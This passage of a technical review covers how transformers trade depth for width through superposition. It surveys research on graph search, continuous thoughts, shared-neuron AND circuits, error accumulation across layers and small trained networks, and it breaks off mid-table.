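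In this scheme, merging partial answers into one vector saves layers, and letting their directions overlap saves dimensions. Because merging makes each vector hold many partial answers, a narrow network that has to search a large graph in few layers may have to let its directions overlap.

In some graphs, the set of nodes reachable from a given node has a more compact description. If all edges in a grid run right or up, a node can reach exactly the nodes that are neither to its left nor below it, so a vector can store the node's two coordinates instead of the whole set. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on disconnected chains, and suggests that the chains lack a simple low-dimensional layout of this kind.

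### Merging in trained models

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* shows that training can find the merging method. The researchers trained six-layer transformers to name the next node on the way from a start to a goal. The input gave every node its own coordinate, so the nodes' directions didn't overlap at first. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, so the researchers built training graphs that required up to 20 steps, with each number of steps equally common, and on which simple heuristics failed. After 883 million examples with at most 41 nodes each, the model was almost perfect.

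They changed attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer, then altered nodes and positions in the input to see what information those weights depended on. They did this for 2,000 test graphs, looking for an unbroken chain of merges that connected the path to the output. They found one in almost every case for the trained models, but not for an untrained one.

Many of the merges did not combine the largest sets available. Six doublings could cover 64 steps and the task needed only 20, so there was little pressure to merge as efficiently as possible. Moving one edge per layer would have covered only six steps, so the model had too few layers for a step-by-step search but more than enough when it merged sets.

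With eight layers, the share of 14 training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. The researchers then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and enlarged the models, but bigger models did not need noticeably less training to solve the task, so a lack of width probably wasn't the main obstacle. Models that could write out their search needed only three or four layers, but they still struggled as the graphs grew.

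Too little depth can also change which method a model learns. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine connectivity in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$. When edges run both ways, each layer can triple a node's reach, because attention can copy the set of reached nodes from any node whose set overlaps its own, and that node may be twice the current radius away. In their analysis, training graphs within the diameter limit push the model towards the exact method, while graphs beyond it push the model towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when trained only on graphs within the limit.

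This is good evidence that a model too shallow for its training data can come to rely on a spurious cue. But the evidence concerns the function the model learns, and a model could count edges without any overlap between its features.

### Feeding the vector back

The savings described so far occur within one forward pass. The training method Coconut gives the model more passes by feeding its final vector, called a *continuous thought*, back into the model in place of a word.

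Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph this way. After $c$ passes, its thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ contains every node within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the direction for node $v$. The first layer copies the two ends of each edge to one position. In the second layer, the thought attends to every edge that starts in $V_c$ and adds the node at its other end. An MLP then removes weak readings and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

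Each pass moves the search only one edge further. The row from A to I would take eight passes, or sixteen layers in sequence, so this method needs more serial steps than merging. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a similar limit in a trained model that applies the same block repeatedly and passes information along one edge each time. The model's accuracy drops to chance if it runs one step fewer than the path requires.

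With the sum, the model doesn't have to try branches one after another, so the number of thoughts it needs is about the graph's diameter. The fastest known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its reasoning in words takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, though nobody has proved that it needs so many.

Zhu and colleagues call the thought a superposition, but use the word differently from Elhage and colleagues. The directions in Zhu and colleagues' proof are at right angles to each other, so the vector needs at least one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and the MLP has one neuron for each word. They note that the vector could have fewer dimensions if the directions were only nearly perpendicular.

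They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on questions that take three or four steps, and it was almost always right. With written reasoning, the same model scored about 75% and a twelve-layer model scored 83%. Guessing would score 50%. When the original two-layer model produced its first thought, edges from reachable nodes received an average attention of 2.12, summed over the attention heads, against 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, these figures were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path received 2.23. The later thoughts therefore strongly favoured one branch rather than representing all reachable nodes equally.

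The training examples showed only one path each, so it is surprising that the model kept any others. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simplified model. During training, attention to edges that leave the current set grows at first and then levels off, unless the correct node is also the one with the most incoming edges. If attention kept growing, the model would commit to the node with the most incoming edges and might lose the correct branch. Attention also levelled off in the paper's experiment, where the model reached 96.2% accuracy.

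### Tests on pretrained models

Models first trained on ordinary text do not seem to use thoughts in this way. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, first tested a method that feeds a model a mixture of word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with its most likely word hardly changed the internal vectors. The average cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors was 0.996. Most mixtures consisted almost entirely of one word. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) similarly found that branches from less likely words usually end at the next step.

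Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by one percentage point at most, because the models had already found the answer in a single pass. Only small models trained from scratch kept several candidates and depended on them. They compared such models at about 15 million parameters each:

| Layers | Width | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
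|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The deeper models gained little from their thoughts, but they were also narrower. A twelve-layer model with the width kept at 768 still fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without thoughts. This is some evidence that a shortage of depth is not the only reason models rely on thoughts, although the training scheme also encouraged that reliance.

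*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps models can search in a single pass. The test used graphs in which several equally long branches leave a centre, and the model had to name the first node of a branch when given its last. A small eight-layer transformer learned to search three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. Each of these models was trained on one branch length, with feedback only on the final answer. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

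These limits are well below what merging or pointers would allow, and adding layers to the small transformer did not raise its limit. Models that had learned to search five steps handled up to eight in testing, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. So the main obstacle was learning the method. In the small transformer, attention ran backwards from the goal along the correct branch, with no sign of growing sets. But each node outside the centre has only one predecessor, so a single pointer is enough to solve this task, and a model that can merge sets would not need to do so here.

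## Computing many features with shared neurons

Adding directions together lets a vector hold many partial answers, but it only collects features that the network already has. To compute a new feature from them, such as "this text is French and gives a recipe", a layer needs neurons. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when present and 0 when absent, a single neuron can compute their AND:

$$a \wedge b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

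Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons if each AND has its own neuron. Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and colleagues showed in 2024 that far fewer are enough if the ANDs share neurons. Their paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, defines a task called Universal AND, in which a single layer must compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features accurately enough that some weighted sum of its neurons gives any one AND to within an error $\varepsilon$. Separate and shared neurons both need only one layer, so sharing reduces the width but not the depth.

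### Random groups of inputs

In the shared version, each neuron receives a random group of features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its group minus one, or zero if none are active. One reads "$a$ and $b$" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose groups contain both.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each group includes each of the 1,000 features with probability 5%. A typical neuron receives 50 features, and a typical pair of features shares $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ neurons. Suppose also that exactly three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are active, and that $x$ and $y$ are any two of the other 997.

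| Pair | Which of its 25 neurons are above zero | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | all of them | 1.05 | 1 |
| $a$ and $x$ | those that also receive $b$ or $c$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| $x$ and $y$ | those that also receive two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.007 | 0 |

The second row shows where the interference comes from. Most neurons for "$a$ and $x$" output zero, because $a$ is the only active feature in their group. But one in twenty also receives $b$, and one in twenty receives $c$. Each neuron adds up its inputs, so $b$ or $c$ has the same effect there as $x$ would. Interference with "$x$ and $y$" requires two unrelated active features in the same group, which is much rarer.

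These are averages, and the reading is noisier for a pair that happens to share few neurons, but a cut-off at one half still gives the right answer for almost every pair. The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron. Each neuron contributes to the readings of about 1,250 pairs, so all the neurons are highly polysemantic.

The method depends on sparsity. When $s$ features are active, the average reading for a pair with only one active member is $0.05(s-1)$. This is 0.1 for 3 active features, 0.5 for 11, and 1 for 21. A reading of 1 is the same as that for a true AND when no other features are active.

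A wider layer can use sparser groups. In a layer of $d$ neurons, the probability of including a feature can fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ while still leaving 25 neurons per pair. Interference falls in the same proportion, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a width proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of features has little effect on this width. With more pairs, it becomes likelier that some pair shares too few neurons, but protecting every pair against this adds only logarithmic factors.

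For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. This is far smaller than $m^2$ when $m$ is huge, but Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 m$ is already about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With an error of 0.1 and no other constants, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, about five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The theorem describes how the width grows with $m$, but it is of little use for predicting the width needed in layers of realistic size.

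Hänni and colleagues also prove that a suitable weighted sum can read any pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Training therefore wouldn't have to find a special arrangement to make the ANDs available. For the same reason, being able to read an AND from a model's neurons doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Inputs that already overlap

The calculation so far assumes that each neuron receives the feature values directly. In a transformer, features reach the MLP through the residual stream, where their directions may already overlap. A neuron can only read a feature with a dot product, so each other active feature typically shifts the result by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, if both the stream and the layer have width $d$.

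These errors add up. With groups as sparse as possible, a neuron receives about $m/\sqrt{d}$ features, ignoring logarithms. Since the errors have random signs, their total is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt d}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\sqrt m}{d^{3/4}}.$$

This stays small only if $m$ is below about $d^{3/2}$, so the width must be at least about $m^{2/3}$. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier post by three of the same researchers, explains the limit this way.

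The 2024 paper gives two different exponents for this case. Its abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, but its theorem on Universal AND with overlapping inputs gives $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, as Shi and colleagues also report. The exponent 2/3 appears in a separate theorem about deep circuits. For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000 neurons and $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000, before logarithmic factors and the allowance for error.

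Both figures are upper limits on the width required, so they don't contradict each other. A corollary in the same paper gives a stronger result than either. If the number of active features is fixed, $d$ neurons can handle $d^2$, $d^3$, or any other fixed power of $d$ features, with an error that still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question: how wide must a stored vector be for every pairwise AND to be readable from it, when each AND has its own readout neuron? It derives exact thresholds for random directions as the number of features grows. For a million features with 20 active, its formulas give between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on whether the readout neurons have a well-chosen bias and whether the requirement is no errors on nearly all inputs or an average number of errors close to zero.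 But reading all the pairs would take half a trillion neurons, so the computation is large even when the vector is narrow.

### Storing features and computing them

Adler and Shavit (2024) study the gap between the two costs in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They ask how many neurons a network needs to compute $m'$ chosen features, such as $m'$ particular ANDs, when inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

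| Task | Neurons needed | For a million features, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Store $m'$ features | $\log m'$ | 20 |
| Compute them, lower limit | $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ | 4,500 |
| Compute them, Adler and Shavit's network | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ | 20,000 |
| Compute them, one neuron each | $m'$ | 1,000,000 |

A layer of $n$ neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with $n$, but can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ new ones. A network is therefore likely to reach its limit on computing features long before its limit on storing them.

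The lower limit comes from counting parameters. Three ANDs can be assigned to three output positions in six ways, so a network that can be set to any of these assignments must have at least six different settings of its weights, which takes three bits. With $m'$ ANDs there are $m'!$ assignments, so the weights need at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which grows as $m' \log m'$. For a million ANDs this is about 18.5 million bits.

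The limit on neurons follows because a layer of $n$ neurons that feeds another layer of $n$ has $n^2$ weights. With 8 bits per weight, a single such layer needs at least 1,520 neurons to hold 18.5 million bits. Four layers would need only 760 neurons each, because the argument does not depend on which layer holds the bits. The argument therefore sets a minimum number of parameters, and it sets a minimum width only once the depth is fixed.

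Adler and Shavit frame the argument as sending a message. Alice encodes a message as one of the $m'!$ orders and sends Bob the weights of a network that computes the ANDs in that order. Bob runs the network on one test input for each AND, sees which output responds, and recovers the order. If the weights took fewer than $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The argument still works if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs below one half, because Alice can use only orders that differ on many test inputs, and Bob can then pick the order closest to the outputs he sees.

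### One task or a family of tasks

The bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in a large family, depending on its weights. Adler and Shavit say that it doesn't limit any particular task. Universal AND, for example, has 499,500 outputs for 1,000 inputs, but it always computes the same ANDs in the same arrangement, so its weights don't need to encode which task to perform. Its width can grow as a power of $\log m$, far below the square root of the number of outputs.

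Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the earlier method beats their lower bound, and attribute this to its inputs and outputs not being in superposition. But they say the bound holds whether or not inputs and outputs are in superposition. Shi and colleagues' explanation seems better. They point out that the earlier method computes a single fixed task, while the lower bound applies to a whole family of tasks. Universal AND also leaves the choice of outputs to the next layer. If that layer uses 5,000 particular ANDs out of 499,500, its weights have to specify which ones.

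A trained language model also performs one fixed task, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. Adler and Shavit reply that the bound applies to the architecture before training, when its weights must be able to encode many possible tasks. This makes it plausible that models are short of parameters for computing features, but the proof doesn't show that any particular model is.

Their own network gives each *output* a random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs there, while Universal AND gives each *input* a random set and uses the neurons where the sets overlap. Giving sets to outputs works well when each input contributes to few outputs. If one input contributed to thousands, its signal would reach a large part of the layer and interfere with the other outputs, so for such inputs the network uses sets like those in Universal AND.

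Adler and Shavit's network gives exact answers, but its basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the width by about $v 2^v \log m$, which for ten inputs is more than 10,000 even without the logarithm. Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Without one, even slight sharing of neurons in a single layer would contradict the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a standard assumption about how fast certain algorithms can run.

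The same kind of sharing works for more than logic gates. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* packs many small neural networks, only a few of which are active at a time, into one large network. How many fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

Networks can also learn through training to compute many features with shared neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a trained layer of 50 neurons appears to compute 100 features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds dense circuits in a toy version of Universal AND.

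### Using width in place of depth

So far, sharing has saved neurons and no layers. The link to depth comes from neurons that combine more than two features at once. Gates with two inputs need two steps to compute the AND of three features, but one neuron can do it directly:

$$a \wedge b \wedge c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2).$$

A neuron with a bias of $-(n-1)$ can compute the AND of any $n$ features. A tree of two-input gates would need $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

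The difficulty is the number of combinations. Among 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 186 billion groups of eight. Eight is the most inputs that three levels of two-input gates can combine. A network needs only the combinations that matter for its task, but removing a layer can greatly increase the number it needs.

Suppose a feature means that a text mentions a drink, a place and a time of day, and that ten words count for each category. A two-layer network can compute this with four neurons: three in the first layer each detect any word from one category, and one in the second computes the AND of their results. With one layer, the direct solution is to compute a three-way AND for each of the 1,000 combinations of one drink, one place and one time. The sum of these ANDs is above zero exactly when the feature is present. Counting how many of the 30 words appear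 isn't enough, because three drinks give the same total as one word from each category.

Sharing neurons can reduce the number needed. In the random-group method, three-way ANDs need a bias of −2 and enough neurons for every triple to occur together in some of them. Keeping 25 neurons per triple at the same 5% probability takes 200,000 neurons, whether there are a hundred features or a thousand. With a separate neuron for each triple, 1,000 features would need about 166 million neurons, but 100 features would need only 161,700, which is fewer than sharing requires at this accuracy.

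Each additional input to the AND multiplies the required width by 20 if the probability stays at 5%. Larger groups would reduce that width but cause more interference. Hänni and colleagues state that a width of about $n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for $n$-way ANDs, but their proof sketch shows only that the errors vanish as the layer grows. According to the earlier post, these errors vanish more slowly than for pairs.

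### How far the depth saving is proved

Hänni and colleagues do state a theorem about reducing depth. Every logical function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, the earlier formula for XOR amounts to $a + b - 2(a \wedge b)$. In a circuit with $L$ levels of two-input gates, each output depends on at most $2^L$ inputs. A single layer that computes all the ANDs of up to $2^L$ inputs can therefore replace the whole circuit, with each output computed as a weighted sum of those ANDs. For a sparse circuit with $m$ gates per level, this layer needs a width of about $\sqrt m$ times a factor that grows exponentially with $L$, according to the theorem.

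The paper gives only a proof sketch, and the weighted sums can be very long. Written this way, the parity of eight bits has 255 terms, with weights as large as 128. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3,280, so each AND must be accurate to about 0.00015 to guarantee a total error below one half. The counting method described earlier computes the same parity with one layer of eight neurons. The earlier post calls the possibly exponential number of terms "a substantial caveat".

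The theorem also compares the shared layer with a circuit of two-input gates, not with a neural network that has separate neurons. A layer with a separate neuron for every many-input AND would be just as shallow but much wider. The reduction in depth therefore comes from using large ANDs, while sharing neurons reduces the width needed to compute them. None of these papers proves that a network with shared neurons needs fewer layers than one of the same width without sharing.

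It is still reasonable to infer that this sometimes happens. If each layer has 10,000 neurons, computing 499,500 ANDs with a separate neuron for each would fill 50 layers. The ANDs don't depend on one another, but a step that needed all of them could only come after the last of those layers. If the ANDs shared neurons, one layer could compute them all approximately, and that step could come in the next layer. A network of fixed width could therefore have more layers left for later steps if it shared neurons, provided that it needs so many features and can tolerate the errors.

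Attention might benefit in a similar way. A position in a transformer selects earlier positions by comparing its *query* vector with their *key* vectors. An earlier position has to produce its key without information about which combination of features a later position will need. In the 2024 post, the researchers suggest that the key could contain all small combinations, so that the query can select any of them with a weighted sum. Computing them all in advance avoids waiting until the needed combination is known. The researchers speculate that real transformers do this, but don't test it.

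Sharing neurons cannot remove the limits on fixed-depth networks described earlier, because those limits hold however a transformer uses its neurons. The tasks that suit sharing best also need little depth. If at most three of $m$ features are active in any input, ANDs of four or more features are always zero, so one layer with a neuron for every feature, pair and triple can compute any function of the input. But tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements adds an active input at every step, so the input as a whole isn't sparse.

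In longer computations, sharing neurons can require more layers. Adler and Shavit compute $k$-way ANDs with a tree of pairwise ones. This takes about $\log_2 k$ rounds of more than one layer each, while a separate neuron for each AND would need only one layer. Their method thresholds the features after each stage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) identifies this thresholding as the reason the method can handle nearly $d^2$ features at width $d$, compared with about $d^{3/2}$ for Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits. Those circuits use $2L$ layers to reproduce $L$ levels of gates, because an error-correcting layer follows each layer that computes. With separate neurons, $L$ layers would be enough.

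## How errors build up across layers, and what correction costs

One shared layer can tolerate a fair amount of interference, because a threshold of 0.5 still separates a reading of 0.1 from a reading of 1. But if the next layer uses that reading directly, it starts from 0.1 instead of 0 and adds interference of its own. Errors that are harmless in one layer can therefore accumulate over several layers and make a longer computation fail.

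### Nine layers of small errors

Suppose a reading should be 0 or 1, the cut-off is one half, and each layer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so after $L$ layers the standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{L}$. After one layer, the cut-off is five standard deviations from the correct value, and about one reading in 3.5 million is wrong. After nine layers, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the cut-off is 1.67 standard deviations away and about one reading in twenty is wrong.

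This assumes that each layer passes on earlier errors unchanged, but some computations enlarge them. When both inputs to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ are present, the output contains the errors of both. In a tree of such ANDs, each layer doubles the variance and then adds new error, so the standard deviation after $L$ layers is $0.1\sqrt{2^L-1}$.

| Layers in sequence | Wrong readings if errors only add up | Wrong readings in a tree of ANDs |
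|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 9 | 5% | 41% |

Interference that always pushes in the same direction is worse than random noise. In the random-group method described earlier, a stray active feature can raise a reading but never lower it. A shift of 0.1 per layer in the same direction reaches the cut-off after five layers.

The relevant depth is the number of shared computations performed in sequence. This number can be much smaller than the number of layers in a transformer, because late layers can read early results directly from the residual stream.

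A network can stop errors from accumulating by rounding. If it rounded every reading perfectly to 0 or 1 after each layer, about one reading in 390,000 would go wrong over nine layers, instead of one in twenty. Two ReLU neurons can do this approximately:

$$r(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

The result is 0 when $x$ is at most 0.25 and 1 when $x$ is at least 0.75, so errors smaller than 0.25 disappear. But this correction takes two neurons per feature, and a network that computes in superposition has fewer neurons than features.

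### Correction layers

The deep circuits in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* round many features with fewer neurons. They alternate between two kinds of layer. One computes ANDs, and the other reduces interference between the resulting features, which still lie in overlapping directions. Both work much like the random-group method. The ReLU removes small stray totals, and averaging over a feature's neurons recovers the feature.

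The correction works if the incoming interference is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a layer of width $d$. It then reduces the interference by a large factor, so the next AND layer can start again with little error. Without correction layers, the error could grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues use them to reproduce circuits whose number of levels grows as any fixed power of the number of features, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Adding these layers doubles the total number of layers.

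A correction layer of width $d$ can handle only about $d^{3/2}$ features, so $m$ features, of which at most $s$ are active at any level, need a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, ignoring logarithms. A million features with three active need 90,000 neurons per layer. Each level takes two layers, so it uses 180,000 neurons, compared with a million if each feature had its own neuron. With ten active features, each layer needs a million neurons, so there is no saving.

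Adler and Shavit's thresholding leaves no error at the end of a stage, so they can chain stages without tracking how errors accumulate. Both methods use extra layers to make long computations reliable. Neither proves that the extra layers are necessary, because both results describe networks that work without ruling out shallower ones.

Hänni and colleagues cite some evidence that trained models correct errors, though they call it weak. In experiments from 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel altered the activations of GPT-2 small and found a plateau around each activation vector, where small changes hardly affected the output. Error correction would produce such plateaus, but other mechanisms might too.

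### Many small networks in one

Interference is harder to control when the shared computations are whole networks instead of single logic gates. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Apollo Research considers $T$ small networks, each with $d$ neurons per layer, inside a large network with $D$ neurons per layer. Only $z$ of the small networks are active on any one input. Each neuron in a small network is represented by several neurons in the large one, which also represent neurons from other small networks. Averaging over these large-network neurons recovers the original neuron's value, as long as few of the small networks that share them are active.

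If each small network had its own neurons, the large network could fit $D/d$ small networks. If they share neurons, the limit is around $(D/d)^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, because a layer of the large network has about $D^2$ weights and a layer of a small one has about $d^2$. For $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 4$, these limits are 250 and 62,500.

The original 2024 analysis contained a mistake about depth. A commenter on the post got the same noise estimate for one layer, but calculated that the noise would grow too much from layer to layer. In August 2025, Apollo Research wrote in an added note that some of the mathematics was wrong but that the errors didn't change the main conclusions much, and linked to a corrected version.

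The corrected analysis follows the error through two layers. In the first, active networks leak into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the second, the weights of those inactive networks process the leaked signal, and some of the result leaks back into the active networks. The largest error therefore first appears in the second layer, and a toy model with only one computing layer misses it. An inactive network has no activations of its own, but its weights are still there, so the error depends on the total number of networks as well as on how many are active. After $l$ layers, the typical error in an active network is about

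$$\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T},$$

ignoring constants. For 557 small networks with one active, and the widths above, this is 0.094 in the second layer. That is close to the 0.1 in the illustration, and it grows with the square root of depth in the same way.

The formula holds only if few small networks are active at once, active networks don't amplify errors in their own input, and inactive networks output zero despite small errors in their input. The ReLU then keeps a neuron in the large network at zero if only inactive networks use it, which blocks most of the paths that errors could take. Without this, the error would be multiplied by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ in every layer. This factor is always above 1 because sharing neurons makes $Td$ greater than $D$. With 557 networks, it is about 1.5.

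### Rotations in a hand-built network

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the corrected theory on a network whose weights were set by hand. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and contains 557 smaller networks, each four neurons wide. Each neuron in a small network is represented by six neurons in the large one. Each small network has to rotate its own two-dimensional vector five times by a fixed angle, but only if its "on-indicator" is 1.

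They added the on-indicator because a plain rotation passes on every error in its input, however small, which violates the condition on inactive networks. Two of the four neurons in each small network carry the vector. The other two keep track of whether the network should be active by rounding the indicator with the formula for $r(x)$ above.

They compared the results with a baseline of guessing the average vector:

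| Networks active at once | Rotations for which the average network beats the baseline | Rotations for which every network does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

According to the theory, the squared error should grow in proportion to depth. The measured error fit this fairly well at first, but then grew faster. Once the error in an indicator exceeds 0.25, rounding no longer removes it. Neurons that should be at zero then activate and pass on more errors, which activate more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure".

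In the comments, one of them says that the method works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. For a network of this size, that allows 250 small networks, exactly as many as would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held for a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 small networks, compared with 2,500 without sharing. So with this method, sharing neurons over several layers seems to help only in wide networks.

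The researchers were testing a general construction and say there are more efficient ways to perform these rotations. For example, copying the on-indicators forward from the input would prevent errors in them from causing a seizure. This works here because the same networks stay active throughout, but it would fail if later layers had to decide which networks to use. The researchers also think more active error correction could keep the computation stable for many more layers, but doubt it would allow many more networks. *Ping pong computation in superposition*, written in response, describes a construction with no noise, but only one small network can be active at a time.

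The researchers also speculate about how language models might memorise so much despite these limits. Looking up a fact may take very few steps, so errors have little chance to accumulate. Many facts may also not need separate circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so the same neurons could produce it without keeping the two facts apart.

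### An argument against sharing neurons at all

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that typical transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

Two of Linsefors's four reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that error correction is probably not worthwhile. The results above support both, at least for the constructions researchers have tried. In the rotation network, errors overwhelmed the computation within a few layers, and the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues double the depth.

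The third reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. GPT-2 small has 12 MLPs with 3,072 neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons write to the same 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. Each MLP, however, needs neurons only for what it computes itself.

The last reason is empirical. VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire for splitting a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in MLPs than there were neurons. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the method finds all the components without merging separate ones. One of the researchers behind *Rotations in Superposition* reports a similar early impression from models like GPT-2 small, where a layer rarely seemed to have more components than neurons.

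Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't settle whether neurons are shared. Sharing works best when the features that use a neuron are rarely active together, so a neuron could serve ten unrelated features and still almost never serve two of them on the same input.

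If Linsefors is right, too little width makes directions overlap in the residual stream, while the neurons stay mostly separate. But the argument from interference is much weaker for computations that take only one step, because there are no later layers where their errors can grow.

### Which way limited depth pushes

A short computation can tolerate more interference in each layer. If errors are independent and only add up, a computation with two steps can have four times as much error per step as one with 32 steps and be equally accurate. In the random-group method, the necessary width is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so the shorter computation could use a sixteenth as many neurons per layer. This favours sharing neurons without correction in shallow networks.

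But a shallow network also has fewer layers available for correction. In a twelve-layer network, a two-step computation might not need any correction, and a six-step computation could have a correction layer after every step. A twelve-step computation would have no room for correction layers, so it would need either separate neurons or a way to suppress errors in the same layers that do the computing, as the rotation network does. Either option takes extra neurons, so a network with too few layers would also run short of width.

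Having more layers than a computation needs can cause a different kind of entanglement. Apollo Research points out that if the large network is deeper than the small ones, a single neuron in a small network can correspond to neurons in several layers of the large one. Anyone who looked at only one layer would see many half-finished computations.

The theory does not show which of these effects is larger. The known constructions give depths and widths that are enough to control errors, but they have no matching lower bounds, so no one can say how much accuracy a network must lose when it has fewer layers. The analyses also don't compare the best shallow network with the best deep one on the same task.

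According to *Compressed Computation*, the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, so that each neuron receives few irrelevant inputs. Toy models with one computing layer don't always learn sparse weights. In preliminary experiments that accompany the corrected theory, one-layer models spread each small circuit over many neurons. When the researcher added noise to the input to imitate errors from earlier layers, the models used few neurons for each circuit. The result is tentative because the loss function did little to encourage separation between circuits, but it suggests that accumulated error leads networks to share neurons less. If so, sharing should be greatest in single-step computations, even inside very deep models.

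## What small networks learn when neurons are scarce

Researchers chose the weights by hand in most of the constructions above, which leaves open whether training finds anything similar. This is easiest to check for single-step computations, because a network with one hidden layer is small enough for someone to examine every weight. The studies below vary the task, the number of neurons or the measure of error, but almost never the number of layers, so they can show how a shortage of neurons or dimensions affects a network, but not how a shortage of layers does.

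### A dense circuit for AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, exactly three of which were active at a time. The network had one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear readout for the 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own coordinate, so the features shared neurons but not input directions.

The hand-built solution to this task connects each neuron to a small random group of inputs. Training produced a much denser solution, in which every neuron receives a sizeable signal from every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron's incoming weights take only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern in which inputs get which value.

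To see how this gives "$a$ and $b$", sort the neurons into four classes by their weights on $a$ and $b$. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, their outputs are:

| Class | Weights on $a$ and $b$ | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only $b$ | Only $a$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
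| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

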